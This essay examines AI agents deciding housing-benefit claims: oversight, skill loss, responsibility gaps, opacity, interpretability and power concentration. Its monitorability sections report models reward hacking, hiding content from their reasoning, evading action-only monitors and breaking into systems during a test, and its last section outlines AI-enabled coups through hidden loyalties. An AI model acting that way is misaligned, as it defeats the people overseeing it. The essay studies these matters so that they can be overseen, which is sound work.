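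Anthropic thinks that experienced users still oversee their agents, but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. On this view, effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. This is plausible for programmers, who see tests fail and have to live with their own bugs. In the benefits office, a mistaken refusal harms the claimant rather than the staff, who might never hear about it unless she complained.

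People also supervised agents less on harder work. Among customers who built their own agents, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users, who tend to supervise less.

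Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Other things also changed over those months, but we would expect this if people check models less as the models improve.

Alignment training can sometimes return a decision to the person who delegated it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping (35% of stops) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Kolt mentions research on "humble" agents, which stay uncertain about what their principal wants and are therefore more likely to ask. But the agent still has to judge when a question is worth asking, because asking about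 every gap would take up the caseworker's day.

### Reliance and lost skill

Every one of these arrangements needs a person who can still tell a good decision from a bad one. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* makes this one of five conditions for legitimately delegating to an agent. The other four are that people authorize the delegation, limit its scope, can understand what the agent did, and can contest it. Mateescu worries that people need to use their judgment to keep it, and that an agent working in the background gives them fewer occasions to do so. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Michael Schrage of MIT similarly argues that every delegation is a choice about which forms of judgment people practice.

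These claims rest on argument rather than measurement, but people could lose a lot of practice. In a later report on some 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic put average use at 20 hours a week, about half a normal working week.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI, before and after those centers introduced AI to point out growths. The doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of these examinations before and 22% after. The two groups of patients may have differed, and spotting growths on a screen is a different skill from weighing an excuse. But the result suggests that experts can lose some of a skill fairly quickly.

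Some skills can be lost without harm, which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, compare to people being unable to navigate by the stars when they have GPS. They count someone as disempowered only if the person ends up holding false beliefs, making value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their values. By this standard, a caseworker who forgets how to do the income calculation by hand has lost little. But if she forgets what a genuine excuse looks like, she can no longer review the agent properly.

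Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant chats, and a larger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its grades were within one level of a human grader's more than 95% of the time, but that is not a very demanding test on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Some people asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner and apparently sent them unchanged. Signs that someone had actually gone against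 their own values, such as regret over a message Claude had drafted, appeared in 0.018% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, since people who regret a message may not come back and mention it.

All of these were chats, not agents at work, and the users had chosen to ask, whereas a benefits claimant doesn't choose to have an agent handle her case. The study's findings about training are more useful. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Even a model trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. Developers who train on users' immediate approval may therefore be teaching models to encourage people to hand over their judgment. This property is contingent, since developers could change it by rewarding something else.

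### The responsibility gap

If an agent makes a bad decision that nobody reviewed, it may be unclear who is responsible. Matthias called this the *responsibility gap*. His argument starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows the manual has control and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible.

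Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that learn while they operate. Suppose an elevator adjusts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive stuck for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale, and nobody in the building told it to do so. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to take the blame, and he thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic.

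Unlike the elevator, a typical language model doesn't change its parameters while it works. But neither the developer nor the office can predict every choice it will make on a new claim, which is enough for Matthias's argument to apply.

Several philosophers reject the conclusion. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates a gap, disagreeing with both the pessimists who want to halt such systems and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. The argument uses Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to shrug this off as bad luck. He still owes the parents an account of what happened and some assurance that he took care. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if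 they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, whether or not they were at fault. When an autonomous vehicle kills someone, those people could include the engineers, the testers, the regulators and the user.

This seems right about accidents, and it shows that Matthias moved too quickly from "nobody is to blame" to "nobody is responsible." But an abundance of responsibility may not help a claimant much. The model's developer, the vendor, whoever set the permissions and the head of the office could each truthfully tell her that others were involved too. Kiener recognizes that this is hard to deal with in practice.

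Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, suggests that a responsibility gap is sometimes welcome. Some choices are bad whichever way they go, and people suffer from having to make them. If two families badly need the last available apartment, a caseworker might be glad not to have to choose, though the family that didn't get it might not welcome the gap.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further than Matthias and formally proves that, under certain conditions, accountability becomes impossible in groups of people and agents. The proof applies to a benefits office only if the office meets those conditions, which its designers can partly control.

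### An official who can answer

An official might have to answer for a system as a whole or for a single decision. The head can explain why the office uses an agent, how staff tested it and what they do about mistakes, and Kiener's argument gives the head a duty to do so. But a claimant who has lost her housing support usually wants to know why *her* excuse wasn't good enough. The driver in Williams's example can truthfully tell the parents that it was an accident, but a refusal is a decision, and only someone who has weighed the case can defend it or admit that it was wrong.

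The office can have such a person for every refusal. This would cost an average of $11 per claim under the earlier invented figures, in which the agent costs $2 per claim, a caseworker's proper review costs $30, and 30% of claims are refused. The caseworker would need the claimant's own letters as well as the agent's summary, enough time to read them, and the freedom to overrule the agent without having to justify it to her manager every time. Good training also helps, because she can work faster if the agent reliably points out the weakest part of its own case and gives its real reasons.

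A cheaper design has a caseworker weigh a refusal only when the claimant asks. If one in five does, the average cost is $2 + 0.3 × 0.2 × $30 = $3.80, which fits the $5 budget that ruled out the $11 design. Everyone who is refused can find an official to answer for the decision. But four in five refusals still take effect without anyone weighing them, and the people who don't ask may include those who are ill, don't read English well or have given up.

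The caseworkers also need to stay in practice. They could decide one claim in twenty before seeing the agent's proposal, which would also show the office how often they and the agent disagree. This adds $1.50 per claim and brings the cost to $5.30, just over the budget. An office under pressure would probably cut this step first, because nobody would notice the difference for a year or two.

Even the $11 design leaves the agent to grant the other 70% of claims by itself. The agent can grant a family less than the family is entitled to, and no caseworker sees the case because it is recorded as a grant. The office could have caseworkers review every award below what the claimant asked for, but it would then have to decide what to do about claimants who didn't know how much to ask for.

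## Opacity

A system is opaque to people who can't find out how it reached a decision. If an agent refuses a claim, a caseworker needs to be able to find out why in order to overrule it sensibly, and the claimant needs to be told why in order to appeal sensibly. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which discusses spam filters, credit scoring and similar software, distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep some systems secret. Many people lack the expertise to understand a system even when they can see it. And some systems learn from data, in a form and at a scale that even their builders struggle to follow. We can call this third source "learned opacity".

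Burrell wrote before AI agents existed, but the distinction still helps, because each kind of opacity leaves different people in the dark.

| | Developer | Benefits office | Claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secrecy** | Knows what it is withholding | Sees what the contract allows | Sees what both the developer and the office choose to disclose |
| **Lack of expertise** | Employs specialists | May have nobody who can interpret a log | Usually needs an adviser |
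| **Learned opacity** | Can inspect every number in the model without knowing what most of them do | Has the same problem, usually with less access | Has the same problem, with no access |

Montes (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems Should Be Evaluated for Structural Governability*, argues that a system can be highly governable for the organization that deploys it but practically ungovernable for its end user. A benefits claimant is in a worse position still, because she isn't the user.

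### Who decides what stays secret

Even a simple system can be kept secret. In the early 2010s Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many budgets fell. The state called the formula a trade secret until a court ordered its disclosure. It was a spreadsheet built on poor data, and anyone with some training in statistics could have found the problem years earlier if the state had released it. A federal judge later ruled that the program violated the claimants' right to due process.

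AI companies make similar choices about what customers see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic offered business customers the raw reasoning, a model-written summary, or nothing readable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives two legitimate reasons for withholding the raw text: competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

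Companies can also let a few outsiders examine information they don't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, but that outsiders could examine this material and report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

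These redactions can be large. Three weeks later, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. It could also publicly disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

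*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that such evaluators check specific claims, such as whether a developer's monitors cover every place where it runs agents internally.

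This kind of secrecy is an institutional choice. The companies already had the information and decided who could see it, so sharing it required no scientific discovery. Competition encourages secrecy, because a developer that publishes its methods helps its rivals, but a law could require the same disclosure from everyone. The new access does little for a benefits office, because METR was studying how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic, not whether a model reads claimants' letters fairly. A ministry that buys agents for hundreds of offices could demand similar access for evaluators who would check the model's fairness.

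Access is of little use to people who can't interpret what they find. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, said evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests. An office can buy expertise by hiring a small technical team. If the team costs $300,000 a year, it adds $5 to the cost of handling each claim in an office with 60,000 claims a year, or 50 cents if ten such offices share it. Claimants need their own experts too, perhaps at a legal aid organization, because the office's engineers work for the other side.

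### Reading a model's internal activity

Learned opacity remains even for a developer with full access and excellent staff. When a language model processes a claimant's letter, each word passes through many layers of calculation, and at each layer the model represents it as a long list of numbers called *activations*. Engineers can print all of these numbers, but they have no labels such as "late" or "bereaved."

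Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's activations represent. A common tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a text has some property. Researchers train it on activations recorded from many texts, each labeled for that property. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect a clear internal signal when a model is cheating on a task to earn its reward.

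A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes too. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, on a model that looked for security flaws in computer code. Their probes detected from the activations whether the model's reasoning included particular steps, but a classifier that read only the text did about as well. When they removed the signal that one probe had found, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Removing random signals of the same kind changed it in 5 to 11 cases. So the signal probably affected the verdict, but much of the effect came simply from disturbing the model.

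*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that translates activations into sentences. The method trains two copies of a model together. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close, the description must have carried much of the information. Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model represented a situation as a test without writing this down. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding, not true or readable descriptions, so investigators have to check each description by other means.

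These tools are useful but fall well short of fully explaining how a model reaches its answers. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the primary defense. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported a similar change of direction at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Two leading teams have thus moved away from seeking the full understanding that would have removed learned opacity. They could return to it, but an office choosing an agent in December 2026 shouldn't count on that.

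Investigators don't always use the interpretability tools that exist. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, mainly by reading roughly 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability. The main model was no longer available to METR or, according to OpenAI, to OpenAI's own researchers. Henry concludes that the model seemed unreadable partly because nobody examined its internals, but grants that the tools for doing so are still at an early stage.

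### What visible reasoning can show

Monitors depend heavily on the reasoning that models write out, called the *chain of thought*. A language model does only a limited amount of calculation for each word it produces, but each word becomes input for the next, so it does better on hard problems if it writes down intermediate steps. The answer then depends on those steps, and a reader can learn something from them. If a model can solve the problem without writing anything, its written reasoning may have little to do with the answer.

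Davies and Bearman list five conditions for such monitoring to work. The model must produce reasoning and need it for hard problems, people must be able to read that reasoning, it must reflect the actual computation, the monitor must catch harmful behavior in it, and it must reveal more than the model's actions do. They found that none of the three leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) reports on all five conditions, though each condition is covered by at least one of them.

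Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the computation behind the answer. Reasoning can be unfaithful because the model settles on an answer early and then produces a plausible justification. To test for this, researchers can add a hint to a question, check that it changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions the hint. They can also replace a written step that seems crucial. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need that step.

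A monitor can fail even with plenty of information. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three AI models the code, the main model's reasoning and answer, and the correct answer, and had the panel grade each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The panel matched the human grade 42% of the time, while grading every analysis as correct would have matched it 53% of the time. Across three main models, the panel identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one case it unanimously accepted a technically impossible claim about a memory error. The panel's members were older OpenAI models, and newer ones might do better. Still, a benefits office that relies on a second AI to check an agent's reasoning should first test that AI on old cases.

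Li and colleagues also found the reverse, a monitor whose success didn't show that the reasoning was useful. The monitor correctly detected when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but a rule that used only the final answer detected this too.

### What rises with capability, and what training changes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had predicted such a decline, based partly on 25 expert interviews. *Evidence & Trends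 in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reports that some of the decline has come faster than AISI expected.

In one test, AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working, and graded each problem by how long a strong student in mathematics competitions would need. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take such a student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model had got beyond about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI explicitly told them to leave the content out, so this test doesn't measure how often models do so in ordinary use. In a simulation, recent models also got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than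 earlier models did.

Minutes spent on competition mathematics don't convert neatly into minutes spent on casework. But a caseworker might weigh a single excuse in ten minutes. If an agent can do the equivalent without written steps, its written reasoning could be least informative about the small judgments that matter to a claimant.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps separate the causes. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control what they write, treating both as imperfect signs of lower monitorability. Models got better at solving problems without written reasoning as their *perplexity* fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and developers lower it during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts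 of text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this relationship. This is the best evidence that opacity rises with capability, because nobody knows how to build a much better model without improving its prediction or finding some substitute for it.

A model's architecture can also make its reasoning harder to read. According to press reports that OpenAI hasn't fully confirmed, GPT-6 Astra passes information through some of its layers repeatedly, so it does more calculation for each word it writes. Some experimental designs go further and replace written steps with lists of numbers. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes this as trading a readable chain of reasoning for efficiency. A developer can decline to use these designs, but may then fall behind competitors. OpenAI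 disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in Astra and released it anyway. Davies and Bearman reasonably conclude that bad publicity may not be enough to preserve readable reasoning.

A model's control over its written reasoning depends more on later training. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase this control. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* counted the lack of control as a safeguard, but by September OpenAI reported that Astra had substantially more control than its predecessors. Google DeepMind found no increase from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. If that finding is right, a more capable model doesn't necessarily have more control over its written reasoning.

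Training can also make reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning contains more information about its own output. In information theory, this quantity is

information = *H*(output) − *H*(output | reasoning)

where *H* is uncertainty, measured in bits. If the office refuses 30% of claims, someone who has not read the agent's reasoning has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the next decision. If the reasoning lets her predict the decision with 95% confidence, 0.29 bits remain, so it has supplied 0.59 bits.

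Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons, such as compression or training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three, but these were experimental models, so it is unclear how much the method would help with the most capable ones. A false reason can also predict a decision perfectly, as long as the model always gives it.

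*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that when models were trained to reason more briefly, their reasoning was mostly less useful for predicting their answers to related questions. It still usually revealed when something added to the question had influenced the answer.

The ability to reason without writing probably comes with more capable models, while training choices affect how informative the written reasoning is and how much control models have over it. Mickens (2026) argues in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* that learned opacity is unavoidable in language models, because they calculate with numbers and use language only at the beginning and end. If this is right, no monitor that relies on a model's words can be completely sound. That seems correct, but people also rely on other evidence that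 isn't completely sound, such as witnesses, so the practical question is how often the evidence misleads them.

### Could a simpler model do the job?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models they can read. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. A short list of rules based on age, sex and past offenses predicted about as well. Rudin thinks simple models often predict about as well as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organized facts.

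An ordinary program can handle much of a benefits decision by adding up wages, comparing the total with a limit and printing every step. Suppose that 80% of claims depend only on wages and dates, and that caseworkers assess the remaining 20% at $30 each. The average cost is then 0.2 × $30 = $6, plus a trivial amount for the program. Claimants would have to enter their wages in the right boxes, which an agent could have done from their payslips. If a quarter of them needed $10 worth of help, the average cost would rise to $8.50, which is more than the $2 agent but less than the $11 design in which a caseworker assesses every refusal the agent proposes.

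A readable program can't understand a letter about a dying mother. The office could assign points to different excuses, but someone would still have to make the difficult judgment of which excuse the letter describes. So with the designs available now, learned opacity is necessary in practice for an agent that handles letters, but not for deciding claims. An office that finds this opacity intolerable can keep agents away from the decisions and accept the drawbacks.

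As a compromise, an agent could read the payslip and pass the wage to a readable program, and the office could ask the claimant to confirm the figure. Nobody would need to know how the agent read the payslip, because anyone could check the figure against it.

### Human officials are opaque too

Nobody can read a caseworker's neurons, and her own account of her reasons may be wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned the position. A caseworker could refuse a claim because the letter was rude and sincerely believe she refused it because the form was late.

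If adoption merely replaces one opaque decision-maker with another, opacity isn't a drawback of adopting agents. In one respect, agents are easier to examine than caseworkers. The office can run 1,000 old claims through the agent, then run them again with only the claimants' names changed, and once more unaltered, since some decisions may change by chance. If 2% of decisions change in the unaltered files and 5% change with the new names, the names are affecting decisions. The office couldn't do this with a caseworker, who would remember the files. The test doesn't require access to the agent's internal activity, but it requires the same version of the model. Henry's point about the model that nobody could query applies here, and an office should insist that its vendor keep each version available for as long as claimants can appeal.

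In other respects a caseworker is easier to understand. Her supervisor has a similar mind and decades of experience with other people's excuses, mistakes and lies, so he can often guess what went wrong and ask her about it. He can also ask a model, but its answer is more generated text, and he has much less experience judging when to believe it. People may acquire that experience, but they will have to start again whenever the vendor replaces the model. People can test agents more thoroughly across many cases, but to understand a single case, questioning a caseworker is probably still more useful than questioning an agent.

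### A reason that a claimant can contest

A claimant who asks why she lost her housing support needs a *reason*, meaning a rule and some facts that are supposed to justify the decision. A list of activations would instead be an *explanation*, an account of what caused the decision. The office might give as its reason that she had to report her new job within ten days, that she reported it after forty, and that her mother's illness excused only the first twenty. She can reply that she sent a letter in the second week, that a different rule applies, or that the funeral took up another week.

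An agent can already write a fluent letter explaining a decision, but the letter may not accurately describe how the decision was made. Li and colleagues point out that a developer may design the explanations it shows users to be clear, persuasive or compliant with policy rather than faithful to the reasoning.

The benefits office can make an agent's stated reason binding even if nobody knows whether it caused the agent's output. American courts generally judge a government agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, and don't let it substitute better ones later. The office could adopt the same rule. If the claimant proves that she did send the letter in the second week, the office has to withdraw its refusal and decide again, and can't reply that the agent had other grounds. This requires an appeal body that enforces the rule, but no progress in interpretability.

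But giving claimants reasons they can contest doesn't protect them from a hidden pattern. Suppose the agent refuses claimants from poor neighborhoods who report late, but forgives lateness elsewhere. Each refused claimant is truthfully told that she reported late, so she will lose her appeal. To discover the pattern, someone has to compare thousands of decisions, rerun files with the addresses changed, or find the signal in the model's activations. A claimant can't do any of these herself, so the office would have to let an outside body do them.

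## Centralization: who can build, shape and hold powerful agents

A benefits office that audits its agent carefully still relies on a model that somebody else built. Critics who say that AI centralizes power can mean that only a few companies are able to build the best models, that whoever trains a model shapes every copy of it, that somebody has to guard the most dangerous models, or that a small group writes the technical standards through which agents reach other systems. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, a world with fifty independent model makers could still have a single standards body.

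### What it costs to build a model

AI companies train and run their models on specialized chips, and a few companies own most of these. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

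The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024, as Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

Training a single strong model costs much less than this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's training data in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. A common AI chip, Nvidia's H100, can do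 about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. So 10²⁶ operations take

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this comes to about $140 million, or less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing that quarter. Most of the rest presumably went to experiments, serving customers, and training runs that never became products.

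Many governments could raise $140 million, but they would have more trouble learning how to spend it, because developers need a great many experiments to find out which training methods work. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms, but still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Better algorithms let others catch up with less computing power. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) worries that Kaplan's figures are bad news for proposed treaties that would control AI by monitoring large data centers, since a smaller, unmonitored one might be enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the figures describe "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones could have used more computing power. That reading is fair, and a leader with both the best algorithms and the most chips would keep some advantage.

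### A public model and borrowed ones

Apertus, a model from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, is an example of what public bodies can build. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a Swiss public consortium trained it as a national model on public supercomputers and released the parameters, data and training code. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this version took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, one-sixteenth of Kaplan's figure. Apertus never matched the best commercial models of its time.

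An office can also use a stronger model that someone else trained. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that others can run and modify it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these models trail proprietary ones, whose weights are not published. For each open-weight model, he looked up its score on an index of general ability and found when a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

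Major open-weight models released since 2024 mostly trailed the leading models by two to six months, so the gap has not obviously widened even though the leaders' spending has risen sharply. Mozilla puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. However, a three-month lag means a larger difference in capability when progress is faster, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

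An organization needs powerful hardware to run a large open-weight model, but it doesn't have to be a giant company. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 1,100 gigabytes, so an office would need at least 14 H100 chips to hold them in memory. A ministry could afford this more easily than a single office. Running such models is also getting easier, since the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

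The ministry could then improve the model itself. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities, largely because of differences in reinforcement learning. A public team could add reinforcement learning to a downloaded model without paying for the pretraining. flyingpenguin compares such independence to that of the Amish, who refuse the public electricity grid because it ties them to outsiders but accept electricity from their own windmills.

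However, another organization built the ministry's model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture at Harvard, distinguishes open-weight models from *open-source* ones, whose developers also publish the data and code that others would need to rebuild them. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. So the ministry can keep its copy forever, but it depends on Moonshot, Amazon or another developer for a better one, and those developers could stop publishing. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open-weight models in 2026 before deciding against it.

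Whether production must be centralized depends on what the models are for. An agent that decides housing claims could run on a model that is several months old, and offices can already get one from several companies in different countries. Dependence on a single producer is therefore contingent for such work. But only a few organizations can afford to build one of the world's best models at any given time, and no available design avoids this, so concentration is practically necessary for work that needs the best models. These organizations don't have to be private companies. European governments jointly pay for the particle accelerators at CERN, and they could pay for chips in the same way. Companies lead today because competition favors those that can earn back their spending from hundreds of millions of customers.

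### Shaping every copy

If an office runs forty copies of a model, all forty have the same parameters and therefore the same tendencies. This is inherent in copying software, and it is usually an advantage because a developer who corrects a mistake can correct it in every copy. It also means that the people who trained the model influence how every office using it handles matters such as late forms.

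The training methods do not restrict that influence to benign uses. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, point out that a developer can use the same technique to make a model refuse to explain how to make a bomb and to make it refuse to discuss a massacre. A developer can choose raters who share its politics or rewrite the principles a model uses to grade its answers. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models must decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In the United States, Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from his company's model, Grok, and its tone soon changed.

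Ball and Hackemann compare three points at which people can shape a model. Filtering the pretraining data is very expensive but changes what the model knows. Later alignment training is cheaper, and its effects still persist. Hidden instructions that a customer adds when running the model cost almost nothing but change it only superficially. A benefits office that rents access to a model can usually only add such instructions, so it can tell the agent to be patient with bereaved claimants but can't change much of what the agent learned in training.

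Developers don't have complete control either. Western models have given censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, even though their developers hadn't asked for this. The censorship apparently arose because the Chinese government had influenced so much of the models' training text.

In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) argue that alignment training now gives a few institutions the power to define "helpful" and "harmful". They quote a 2022 paper on training with human feedback in which OpenAI admits that no one can align a system to everyone's preferences at once. They want communities to shape models for particular uses, with real influence over the result and room for disagreement. Consulting people isn't enough to achieve this. In one experiment, about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for an Anthropic model, but Anthropic carried only one of the principles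 they had voted for into its later models.

For the benefits office, the proposal might mean that claimants, caseworkers and lawyers write the guidance on what counts as a good excuse, and that the ministry trains an open-weight model on it. This would be feasible, so adopting agents doesn't have to leave the original developer in control of them. But if every office used the ministry's version, the ministry would shape every copy, though unlike an AI company it would at least answer to a legislature.

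### When power needed many hands

A leader who wants to do something illegal usually needs many people's help, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group could seize power without those people's cooperation.

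Davidson and his colleagues describe several ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could order that military AI systems obey him personally. An insider at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to him, and that model might pass the loyalty on to later models it helped build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. They recommend rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits to look for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the strongest capabilities so that different bodies can check one another.

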